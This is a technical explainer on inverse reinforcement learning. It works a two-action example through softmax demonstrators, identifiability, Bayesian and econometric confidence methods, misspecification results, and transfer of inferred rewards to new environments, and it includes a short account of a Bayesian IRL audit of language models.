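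$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}.$$

A higher temperature $\lambda$ makes choices more random, and as $\lambda$ falls to zero the demonstrator becomes an optimal expert. The Q-values assume that the demonstrator will keep choosing by the same rule, and they include a bonus for the randomness of those later choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) describes the economists' version of the rule, in which the agent always takes the best action but its rewards include random shocks that the researcher cannot see. In that version, a lane change that looks like a mistake may have had a good reason that is missing from the data.

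In the two-action example, later randomness is worth the same in $G$ and $L$ and cancels out. The advantage of $a$ over $b$ is therefore still $0.4-x$. With $\lambda=1$, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Reward for $b$ | Advantage of $a$ | Chance of choosing $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x=-0.6$ | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| $x=-0.1$ | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| $x=0.3$ | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| $x=0.5$ | −0.1 | 0.475 |

An optimal expert would take $a$ every time under the first three rewards. If a demonstrator takes $a$ 73.1% of the time, the exact test accepts only $x=0.4$, because an optimal expert takes both actions only when they are equally good. The softmax rule instead gives $x=-0.6$.

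Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a noisy demonstrator takes every action with positive probability. If the demonstrator can also reach every state, long enough recordings show where every action leads, so no separate behavioural data are needed. This can take a very long time. At $\lambda=1$, an action worth 10 less than its only alternative occurs about once in 22,000 choices.

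### A likelihood-ratio comparison

The likelihood of a reward is the probability that it gives to the recorded choices. To compare $x=-0.6$ with $x=-0.1$, we divide one likelihood by the other. Each $a$ in the data multiplies the odds in favour of $x=-0.6$ by $0.731/0.622$, or about 1.17, and each $b$ multiplies them by $0.269/0.378$, or about 0.71. If $x=-0.6$ is true, each choice adds on average

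$$0.731\ln\frac{0.731}{0.622}+0.269\ln\frac{0.269}{0.378}\approx 0.026$$

to the logarithm of the odds. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to $\ln 20\approx 3.0$ nats, so we can expect to reach them after about 114 choices.

After 114 choices, about half of all datasets still give odds below 20 to 1 for the right reward, and about one in nine favours the wrong one. It takes about 390 choices to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least 20 to 1. Reaching those odds takes about 270 choices on average for the rewards with $x=0$ and $x=0.3$, which an optimal expert's behaviour can never separate.

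The comparison also limits the risk of strongly favouring a wrong reward. If one reward is true, the probability that a particular rival's likelihood ever reaches 20 times the true reward's is at most 5 per cent, however long the recording continues. This ratio always averages 1 over possible datasets, so it can't often be large.

However, a likelihood ratio only ranks the candidates. Suppose the candidates are $x=0.5$ and $x=2$, and the demonstrator takes $a$ 73 times out of 100. The ratio strongly favours $x=0.5$, although that reward predicts only 47 or 48 choices of $a$. A sanity check must also compare each reward's predictions with the data. In 95 per cent of samples of 100 choices, the number of times the demonstrator takes $a$ is roughly 64 to 82 if $x=-0.6$ and 53 to 72 if $x=-0.1$. A count of 73 is consistent with $x=-0.6$ but not with $x=-0.1$.

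### What the action frequencies identify

These comparisons assumed that we already knew the values of $G$ and $L$. Cao and colleagues show what the policy identifies without such knowledge. For a discounted problem with a known temperature, every reward that produces a given policy has the form

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. The softmax rule makes $\lambda\ln\pi(a|s)$ equal to $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V$ is the value function. Since $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, rearranging gives the formula with $v=V$. The main step in the proof is to show that, for any other choice of $v$, the resulting reward has $v$ as its value function and produces the same policy.

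The formula matches the one for an optimal expert, except that $-\lambda\ln\pi(a|s)$, which we can estimate from the data, replaces the unknown penalty $\zeta$. If $G$ is worth $D$ more than $L$, an optimal expert who takes $a$ implies only that $x\le 0.4D$, while a noisy demonstrator who takes $a$ with probability 0.731 implies that $x=0.4D-1$. The rewards with $D=1$, $x=-0.6$ and with $D=0$, $x=-1$ both satisfy this equation, so their likelihood ratio is exactly 1 on every dataset from this environment.

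Cao and colleagues also note that a problem with $n$ states and $k$ actions has $nk$ unknown rewards, while the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent constraints, leaving $n$ degrees of freedom. A discounted problem the size of the driving data, with 80 states and three actions, would have 240 unknown rewards and only 160 constraints.

Setting $v$ to zero gives the reward $\lambda\ln\pi(a|s)$, which restates the behaviour much as $r_{BC}$ did and matches the data perfectly. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is still useful for comparing policies. Every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between two policies, provided the transition model and discount factor stay the same. In the example, always taking $a$ is worth 1 more than always taking $b$ under every reward that satisfies $x=0.4D-1$. The demonstrator loses 1 unit of value in 26.9 per cent of choices,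 so all these rewards have the same optimality gap, 0.269.

The temperature $\lambda$ adds further ambiguity. Van der Laan and colleagues set it to 1, because behaviour does not identify it separately from the scale of the reward. Even with $D$ fixed at 1, $x=-0.6$ at $\lambda=1$ and $x=-0.1$ at $\lambda=0.5$ both predict that the demonstrator takes $a$ 73.1 per cent of the time.

### What further environments and discount rates add

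The policy does not identify $v$ because the Q-values mix immediate rewards with the value of later states. Observing the same demonstrator in a second environment can separate the two. Suppose $b$ leads to $G$ there with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4. The advantage of $a$ is then $0.1D-x$, and substituting $x=0.4D-1$ gives $1-0.3D$. If the demonstrator now takes $a$ 66.8 per cent of the time, the advantage is 0.7, so $D=1$ and $x=-0.6$.

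A change in the discount rate can also give a second equation in the two unknowns. If the demonstrator gives second-stage rewards half their previous weight, the advantage of $a$ becomes $0.2D-x$.

Cao and colleagues prove that two policies identify the reward up to a constant if the two problems are "value-distinguishing". In such problems, adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves both policies the same. They note that two environments are typically enough if actions have sufficiently varied effects on where the agent goes next. If no reward fits both policies, the demonstrator did not follow the softmax rule with the same reward in both problems.

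They warn that estimates can be unstable when the two problems are too similar. If $b$ led to $G$ with probability 0.41 in the second environment, the advantage would be $1-0.01D$. An error of 0.03 in measuring the change in advantage would then shift the estimate of $D$ by 3, compared with 0.1 when the probability is 0.7. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds confidence sets for the reward by adding up the information from several transition models. A change in the reward goes undetected only if none of the models reveals it.

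In a single environment with a deadline, changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches can sometimes identify the reward up to a constant, provided the reward is the same at every stage and the final reward is known. Cao and colleagues' conditions for this require that the agent can reach every state and that different action sequences divide its time among the states in sufficiently varied ways.

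### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar model of noisy choice to give every possible reward a probability. They start with a prior distribution $P(R)$ over rewards and update it with the demonstrator's recorded choices $(s_i,a_i)$:

$$P(R\,|\,\text{data})\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)}}{Z_i(R)}.$$

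$Q^*$ assumes optimal behaviour after the current action, and $\alpha$ represents confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. $Z_i(R)$ makes the probabilities of the available actions sum to 1. It depends on the reward, so it cannot be left out. Without it, each choice of $a$ in the two-action example would contribute $e^{0.8\alpha}$ whatever $x$ is, and would provide no evidence about $x$. The paper proves that its sampling method converges quickly, but the proof treats the normalising constant as the same for all rewards and drops it, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover the formula above.

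"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggests a Gaussian or Laplace prior for problems where most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior for planning problems with a few valuable goals. It also shows that Ng and Russell's early algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, samples rewards from the updated distribution (the posterior). It moves between neighbouring points on a grid of rewards and is more likely to move to more probable ones. Recomputing the best policy at each point would be slow, so it keeps the current policy until the new reward makes another action better. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the sampled rewards was closer to the true reward than the output of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it led to better policies. The demonstrators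 in these tests had either stopped learning early or planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

One way to screen candidate rewards is to set aside those with low posterior probability. If $x=-0.6$ and $x=-0.1$ are equally probable beforehand and the data are 20 times as likely under $x=-0.6$, then the posterior probability of $x=-0.6$ is about 95 per cent. If $x=-0.1$ was 20 times as probable beforehand, the same data make the two equally probable.

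### Credible sets and confidence guarantees

A 95 per cent credible set contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability, so it depends on the prior. More data usually make this dependence fade if the data identify the reward, but otherwise part of it remains however much data there is.

Unlimited data from the demonstrator who takes $a$ 73.1 per cent of the time would establish that $x=0.4D-1$, but all rewards that satisfy this equation fit the data equally well. The prior alone determines how probable each of them is relative to the others. If the prior for both $x$ and $D$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 95 per cent credible interval for $D$ runs from about $-1.5$ to $2.2$. If the truth is $D=3$ and $x=0.2$, the interval excludes it however much data we collect from this environment. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the interval would run from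 about $-18$ to $19$.

A confidence guarantee must hold whichever reward is true, including $D=3$. If the true reward were drawn from the prior, the credible set would contain it 95 per cent of the time on average, but it could still miss particular rewards every time. PIRLO's guarantee applies to every possible reward, as long as its assumptions about the expert and the data hold.

### Confidence regions from econometrics

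*Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models* (Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer, 2007) develops a general method for building confidence regions when the data only partly identify a parameter. The method uses a criterion function that is zero for every parameter value consistent with the true distribution of the data and positive for all others. The confidence region consists of the values at which an estimate of this function is at or below a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen so that, in large samples, the region contains the whole set of consistent values with a preset probability.

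One of their examples is close to IRL with an optimal expert. A firm picks one of two options, so its expected profit from that option must be at least as high as from the other. In the two-action example, the corresponding condition is $x+q\le p$, where $p$ and $q$ are the chances of reaching $G$ after $a$ and $b$. A suitable criterion based on $n$ tries of each action is

$$\widehat C(x)=\big(\max\{0,\;x+\hat q-\hat p\}\big)^2.$$

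With estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 from 1,000 tries of each action, the econometric 95 per cent region is $x\le 0.43$. With the same data and $\delta=0.05$, PIRLO would reject only rewards above about 0.57. The econometric region is tighter because it uses a large-sample approximation and covers only one inequality. It corresponds only to PIRLO's outer set, so it cannot be used to certify a reward.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) distinguishes regions that cover the whole set with a stated probability from regions that cover each value in it with that probability. Regions of the second kind can be smaller and are enough for testing one reward chosen in advance. PIRLO's outer set, like the region of Chernozhukov and colleagues, covers the whole set.

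In more complicated models, the cut-off has no simple formula. *Debiased Inference for Bounding Wage Inequality with Many Controls* (2026) obtains it by subsampling, which repeats the calculation on many smaller parts of the data. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) obtains it by simulating draws from a distribution that combines the criterion with a prior. Applying the second method to IRL would mean sampling rewards as in the Bayesian method, but keeping every reward whose likelihood is high enough, whatever its prior probability. All rewards with $x=0.4D-1$ have the same likelihood, so the region would include both the $D=3$ and $D=1$ rewards on this line or neither.

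Recent work on noisy demonstrators often estimates a quantity that the data do identify. Van der Laan and colleagues construct large-sample confidence intervals for differences in policy value, correcting for the bias that flexible machine-learning estimates introduce. The two-action example needs no such correction. If the demonstrator takes $a$ in 731 of 1,000 choices, the 95 per cent interval for the advantage of $a$ is about 0.86 to 1.14.

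Intervals for the reward itself require an extra condition called a normalisation. A common one sets the reward of one chosen action to zero in every state. In the example, this would force $D=0$ and $x=-1$, even if the true values were 1 and $-0.6$. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one of the compatible rewards and studies how errors in the estimated policy affect it. An interval from either approach can therefore be narrow partly because of the rule used to choose a reward.

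### A Bayesian audit of language models

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian IRL to language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They treated a prompt as a state and the model's whole response as a single action, so each episode has only one step. For the main test, they trained models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward from pairs of responses, one from the trained model and one from the original.

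One study assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, and that the two-option softmax rule gives the probability that the trained model's response is preferred. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text by an average of 1.3 standard deviations for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.8 for an 8-billion-parameter one. On a separate test of helpfulness, they ranked about 73 per cent of the pairs correctly for both models.

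Bou and colleagues divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. Their most useful result comes from training the original model on the recovered rewards. The first round's reward led to incoherent text that avoided toxic words, while rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. This is good evidence that the later rewards work for this purpose, though other rewards might work equally well.

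They also report that the posterior narrowed over the rounds, and take this as evidence that the ambiguity shrank. This is less convincing because their approximate posterior treats the feature weights as independent. In the two-action example, the same approximation would become very narrow for both $x$ and $D$ as data accumulated, even though the data only establish that $x=0.4D-1$. Exact Bayesian updating also gives the same posterior whether data arrive all at once or in five rounds, so if they used the same data when comparing five rounds with one, the much narrower posterior from five rounds must come from the approximation.

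Bou and colleagues suggest using the remaining uncertainty to flag prompts where the recovered reward is unreliable, which is similar to returning an undecided verdict. This uncertainty correlated at 0.989 with how unusual a response's features were compared with the training data. Much of that correlation is built into the model, because the uncertainty of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their average. The uncertainty can flag unfamiliar text, but not cases where two different rewards explain familiar text equally well.

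## What passing or failing the check does not show

PIRLO and CATY-IRL test whether the expert's behaviour in one environment is optimal, or close to optimal, under the candidate reward. People who run the check may also want to know whether the expert was pursuing that reward, or whether a machine trained on it will behave well in another environment. Answering either question requires further assumptions, which the two datasets cannot confirm.

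### When the expert is mistaken

Suppose the true reward in the two-action example has $x=0.5$, and the expert wrongly believes that $b$ leads to $G$ with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4. The expert then values $b$ at $0.5+0.1=0.6$ and takes $a$, which is worth 0.8. Action $b$ is really worth 0.9, so the mistake lowers the expert's expected reward by 0.1.

PIRLO estimates where actions lead, not where the expert believes they lead. At a radius of 0.2, it leaves every reward with $0.2<x\le 0.6$ undecided, including the true one. With enough data to reduce the radius to 0.05, it rejects every reward with $x>0.45$ and so wrongly rejects the true one.

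PIRLO's guarantee still holds here, because taking $a$ isn't optimal under $x=0.5$. The error is to treat the rejection as evidence about what the expert wanted, which is valid only if the expert chose optimally.

A graded test avoids this false rejection if its threshold is at least 0.1, but it also accepts a larger set of rewards. Worse mistakes need higher thresholds. An expert who believes that $b$ never leads to $G$ takes $a$ for every $x$ up to 0.8, and at $x=0.8$ this loses 0.4. A threshold of 0.4 accepts every $x$ up to 0.8, the same limit as when nobody had tried $b$, so the data on $b$ no longer help to reject anything.

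If the expert can tell us what they believed about $b$, we can use that belief instead of a threshold. With a belief of 0.1, the correct limit is $0.8-0.1=0.7$. A threshold of 0.1 would still reject $x=0.6$, although $x=0.6$ explains this expert's choice just as well as $x=0.5$ does.

### How much error the standard assumptions tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how wrong an assumption about behaviour can be before the learned reward becomes badly wrong. They describe the assumption as a behavioural model, a function that turns each reward into a policy. The algorithm assumes a model $f$, but the demonstrator follows a different model $g$. On seeing the policy $g(R)$, the algorithm returns some reward $R'$ with $f(R')=g(R)$. They call $f$ "$\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$" if four conditions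 hold:

1. If $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\epsilon$.
2. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the distance is also at most $\epsilon$, so the algorithm is accurate when its assumption is correct.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce.
4. The two models differ.

A "STARC" metric measures the distance between two rewards. It removes shaping terms and other differences that never affect expected returns, scales what remains of each reward to length 1, and takes half the ordinary distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways.

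*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also applies an all-or-nothing standard, under which the learned reward must have exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward, or must rank all policies in exactly the same order. The table shows which errors are tolerable under each assumption.

| Assumed behaviour | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
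|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Softmax choice now, optimal behaviour afterwards | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong temperature |
| Softmax choice at every step (maximum causal entropy) | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The first row applies to the exact sanity check. If a demonstrator departs from the optimal actions in any state, only rewards with different optimal policies can produce the set of actions shown, even if the learner sees every optimal action in every state. The second row is more encouraging, because people may well choose the best action most often without following the softmax formula.

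Assuming the wrong temperature is tolerable when learning a reward, because the learner learns a rescaled reward that ranks policies the same way. When testing a fixed reward, however, it can lead an analyst to reject the true one. For example, if the true reward has $x=-0.1$ and the temperature is 0.5, an analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 expects $a$ to occur less often than it does and, given enough data, rejects the true reward. Testing the candidate at every positive scale avoids this error.

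Errors about the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that with a wrong transition model or discount factor, none of the three assumptions can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error. For the discount factor, this holds only if actions affect where the agent goes. The proof for transitions uses rewards that also depend on the next state, but the two-action example shows a similar effect without them. Suppose $G$ is worth 100 and $b$ gives a reward of 39.5. Then $a$ is worth 80 and $b$ is worth 79.5, so an optimal expert takes $a$. An analyst who puts the chance that $b$ leads to $G$ at 0.41 values $b$ at 80.5, expects the expert to take $b$, and so rejects the true reward.

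The STARC metric makes this case look worse than it is in practice. It treats a preference for $b$ over $a$ as a complete reversal, although choosing $b$ loses only 0.5 out of 80. A graded test with a threshold of 1 would accept the reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their metric is strict and that a weaker one might permit some guarantees. They also suggest restricting the possible rewards. For example, if we know that $G$ is worth at most 10, an error of 0.01 in the probability moves the limit on $x$ by at most 0.1. However, it is hard to choose a restriction that doesn't exclude the true reward.

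Skalse and Abate also prove that if a model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, then even a tiny change in the policy can reverse the learned ranking. For example, a softmax demonstrator with a temperature of 1 takes $a$ 50.025 per cent of the time when $x=0.399$ and 49.975 per cent when $x=0.401$. The two rewards rank the actions in opposite ways, but no ordinary dataset could distinguish them. However, the choice of action matters very little in such cases. Skalse and Abate note that their proof only establishes this problem for rewards very close to zero, which they expect to be uncommon.

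### Why constant rewards always pass

The exact check cannot show that the optimality assumption is wrong, because at least one reward passes no matter what the expert does. A constant reward, such as zero, gives the same amount for every action in every state, so every policy is optimal under it. PIRLO can certify a constant reward without any data on where actions lead.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains why no test of behaviour can exclude constant rewards without making other mistakes. An agent with a constant reward has no reason to prefer any policy, so it may act exactly like an agent that is trying to reach $G$. An algorithm that always recognises the indifferent agent must output "constant" for this behaviour, which is wrong when the agent is trying to reach $G$. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the two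 agents may behave identically in all of them.

The paper therefore redefines success so that an algorithm must identify every non-constant reward, up to its scale and an added constant, but may return anything if the true reward is constant. This in effect assumes that the agent has a goal. That assumption is reasonable for a driver on a motorway, but it does not come from the demonstrations.

Some rewards are uninformative without being constant. In the two-action example, the reward with $x=0.4$ makes $G$ better than $L$, but both actions are worth 0.8, so it fits an expert who takes $a$ and one who takes $b$ equally well. A user can detect such rewards by checking whether the best and worst achievable returns are equal. If they are, the reward fits any behaviour in that environment.

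To make the test stricter, the user can add a margin of, say, 0.05 to the reward of every action that the expert declined and run the check again. A constant reward now fails because the declined actions have higher rewards. The reward with $x=0.3$ still fits, since 0.35 is below the limit of 0.4. But the test also rejects a reward with $x=0.38$, which might be the true one. To exclude constant rewards this way, the user has to assume that the expert was never close to indifferent.

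### Using a certified reward in another environment

Two rewards that fit the same demonstrations can favour different actions after the environment changes, as $x=0$ and $x=0.3$ do when the chance that $b$ leads to $G$ rises to 0.7. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three behavioural models, changing where a single action leads is enough to produce extreme disagreement. Whatever the demonstrator did, some pair of rewards that fit that behaviour equally well will rank policies in opposite or nearly opposite ways in the new environment. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, provided that actions affect where the agent goes.

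For the noisy demonstrator who takes $a$ 73.1 per cent of the time, every reward with $x=0.4D-1$ fits, where $D$ is how much more $G$ is worth than $L$. If $b$ now leads to $G$ with probability 0.41 instead of 0.4, the advantage of $a$ becomes $1-0.01D$. With $D=0$ the advantage is 1 and $a$ is better, but with $D=200$ it is $-1$ and $b$ is better. If $D$ is between 0 and 10, the advantage stays between 0.9 and 1. A justified limit on the size of rewards therefore makes small changes safe in this example, but not large ones.

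### Demonstrations across environments and tasks

Checking a candidate reward in several environments is a better remedy, because the reward must fit the expert's behaviour in all of them. If the expert still takes $b$ when it leads to $G$ with probability 0.65, $x$ must be at least 0.15, which rules out $x=0$. If we know that $x$ lies between $-0.2$ and 0.8, each well-chosen environment halves the range, and ten are enough to find $x$ to within 0.001.

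*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to problems with many states, assuming that rewards depend only on the state. The learner first builds environments in which the agent can either stay in one state or move to another. Each choice shows which of the two states the agent prefers, and a knockout contest finds the best and worst states. For each state, the learner then searches for the $\alpha$ at which the agent is indifferent between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. The state is then worth $1-\alpha$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner can run these searches for all states at once, so about 30 environments are enough for a thousand states and an error of 0.001.

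Few researchers can redesign an environment so freely. When only certain environments are available, the paper recommends choosing, each time, the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of remaining rewards. This rule needs at most $n\ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments to come within $\epsilon$ of the volume that the best strategy can guarantee to eliminate with $n$ environments, where $V$ is an upper bound on the initial volume.

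The paper tests the approach on 10 by 10 mazes where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The experimenter can change only the walls. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square. A better selection rule could not have fixed this, because a single maze left too much ambiguity about the rewards.

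In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split a person's reward into a part that stays the same across tasks and a part specific to each task. A driver might always care about courtesy to others, while a particular task adds a reward for parking in a certain space. The task's reward is given, and the learner tries to infer the constant part.

If the learner chooses the tasks, on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations are enough, however many states there are. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays, the lasting reward and the task reward for that state add up to at least 0. The learner then adjusts the task rewards and repeats the comparison for all states at once.

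The more realistic case is one in which the learner doesn't choose the tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps a region of possible rewards and plans for the one at its centre. Each demonstration shows that part of the region cannot contain the true reward, and the learner removes it. For $d$ unknown reward values between $-1$ and 1, the number of corrections is at most

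$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

With ten unknown values and $\epsilon=0.1$, the upper bound is about 1,065 corrections. It holds for any sequence of tasks, including one chosen to mislead the learner. Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ corrections in the worst case, so their upper bound may be too high by a factor of about $d$.

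A learner that needs few corrections may still not have found the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration without ever learning why the expert acts that way. Changing only the task's reward may not be enough to identify the expert's reward either. In the two-action example, adding a bonus for taking $b$ shows how large the bonus must be before the expert switches. This reveals $0.4D-x$, but no choice of bonus reveals $D$ and $x$ separately. Amin and colleagues prove that identification is possible in a fixed environment if its policies differ in enough ways, and that the error grows as this variety shrinks.

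All these guarantees assume that the demonstrator is optimal in every new task, so they can fail if the demonstrator has mistaken beliefs. Suppose the expert with $x=0.5$ always believes the chance that $b$ leads to $G$ is 0.3 lower than it is. As an experimenter raises this chance, the expert switches to $b$ at 0.6 instead of 0.3. The experimenter then concludes that $x=0.2$, and a more precise search gives the same wrong answer. The expert may also know less about an unfamiliar environment than about the one in the original recordings.

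### Choosing among the rewards that pass

Often a policy for the new environment has to be chosen without further demonstrations. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) divide earlier methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits and plan for it. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards that fit. The rest minimise the average loss, which Lazzati and Metelli favour as a compromise.

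The average reward, called the centroid, is easy to use because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. The policy that is optimal for the centroid therefore has the lowest average loss.

However, the feasible set is unbounded, so the user has to choose a bounded part of it, and that choice can change which action is better. Suppose $G$ is worth 1 and $b$ now leads to $G$ with probability 0.7. If $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere from $-1$ to 0.4, its average is $-0.3$, and $a$ is better, with a value of 0.8 against 0.4 for $b$. If the range is 0 to 0.4, the average is 0.2, and $b$ is better, with a value of 0.9 against 0.8 for $a$.

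A common choice is to give equal weight to all rewards between $-1$ and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They instead limit the values of states and the advantages of actions, which gives every deterministic policy the same total weight. They acknowledge that this equality may not hold in the new environment.

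The centroid for an optimal expert follows from the formula in the first section, which writes every feasible reward as a shaping term built from a value function $V$, minus a penalty $\zeta$:

1. The allowed values of $V$ are symmetric around zero, so the shaping terms average to zero.
2. The penalty is always zero for the expert's action and has the same average for every other action.
3. After rescaling, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in every state that the expert visits.
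4. In unvisited states, any action could be the expert's, so each gets $1/A$, where $A$ is the number of actions.

In the states that the expert visits, this matches $r_{BC}$, the copying reward that PIRLO certified for all ten drivers. For a softmax demonstrator, the centroid is the logarithm of each action's probability, which also restates the behaviour. Averaging over all the rewards that explain the behaviour removes most of the information that made each of them useful. In the two-action example, the centroid gives $G$ no higher reward than $L$, so a planner keeps taking $a$ even if $b$ becomes certain to lead to $G$.

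The centroid still has some practical advantages. If the assumed behavioural model is correct, planning with the centroid in the original environment produces an optimal policy under the true reward. Estimating the centroid requires only the expert's recordings. If a deterministic expert visits 100 states, each in at least 1 per cent of trajectories, about 760 sufficiently long trajectories give the exact centroid with 95 per cent confidence.

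Lazzati and Metelli also ran simulations on 10 by 10 grids in which the new environment reversed the direction of every movement action. The centroid's policy closely resembled one designed to reproduce the expert's visits to states and use of actions. These tests show that the method imitates the expert in a new environment, but not how well its policy serves the expert's actual goals.

### Which verdict is safest to act on

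A certification is safest to rely on when the goal is to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment. If the reward also passes with a margin, which rules out constant rewards and ties, a planner that finds an optimal policy will do what the expert does, including any mistakes. A planner using the reward with $x=0.3$ takes $a$, as does the expert, whose true reward has $x=0.5$.

When the aim is to copy the expert, a rejection is a sound reason not to train on the candidate reward. It means that some other policy gets more reward than the expert's under that candidate, so a planner that successfully optimized it would behave differently from the expert. This holds even if the expert is not rational, but both acceptance and rejection still require data that meet PIRLO's conditions.

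Passing the check cannot show that a reward is what the expert wanted, because other rewards pass too. A failure can rule out a candidate if we also assume that the expert knew where each action led and chose the best one. If we know only that the expert's loss is below some limit, a graded test should use that limit as its threshold.

The safest rejections of this kind do not depend on what the expert believed about the declined actions. If the expert knows that $a$ is worth 0.8, a reward with $x=0.9$ cannot explain taking $a$, because $b$ would immediately give more reward, whichever state it led to. Rejecting $x=0.5$ does depend on the expert knowing how often $b$ leads to $G$, so it is worth checking this with the expert before discarding that reward.
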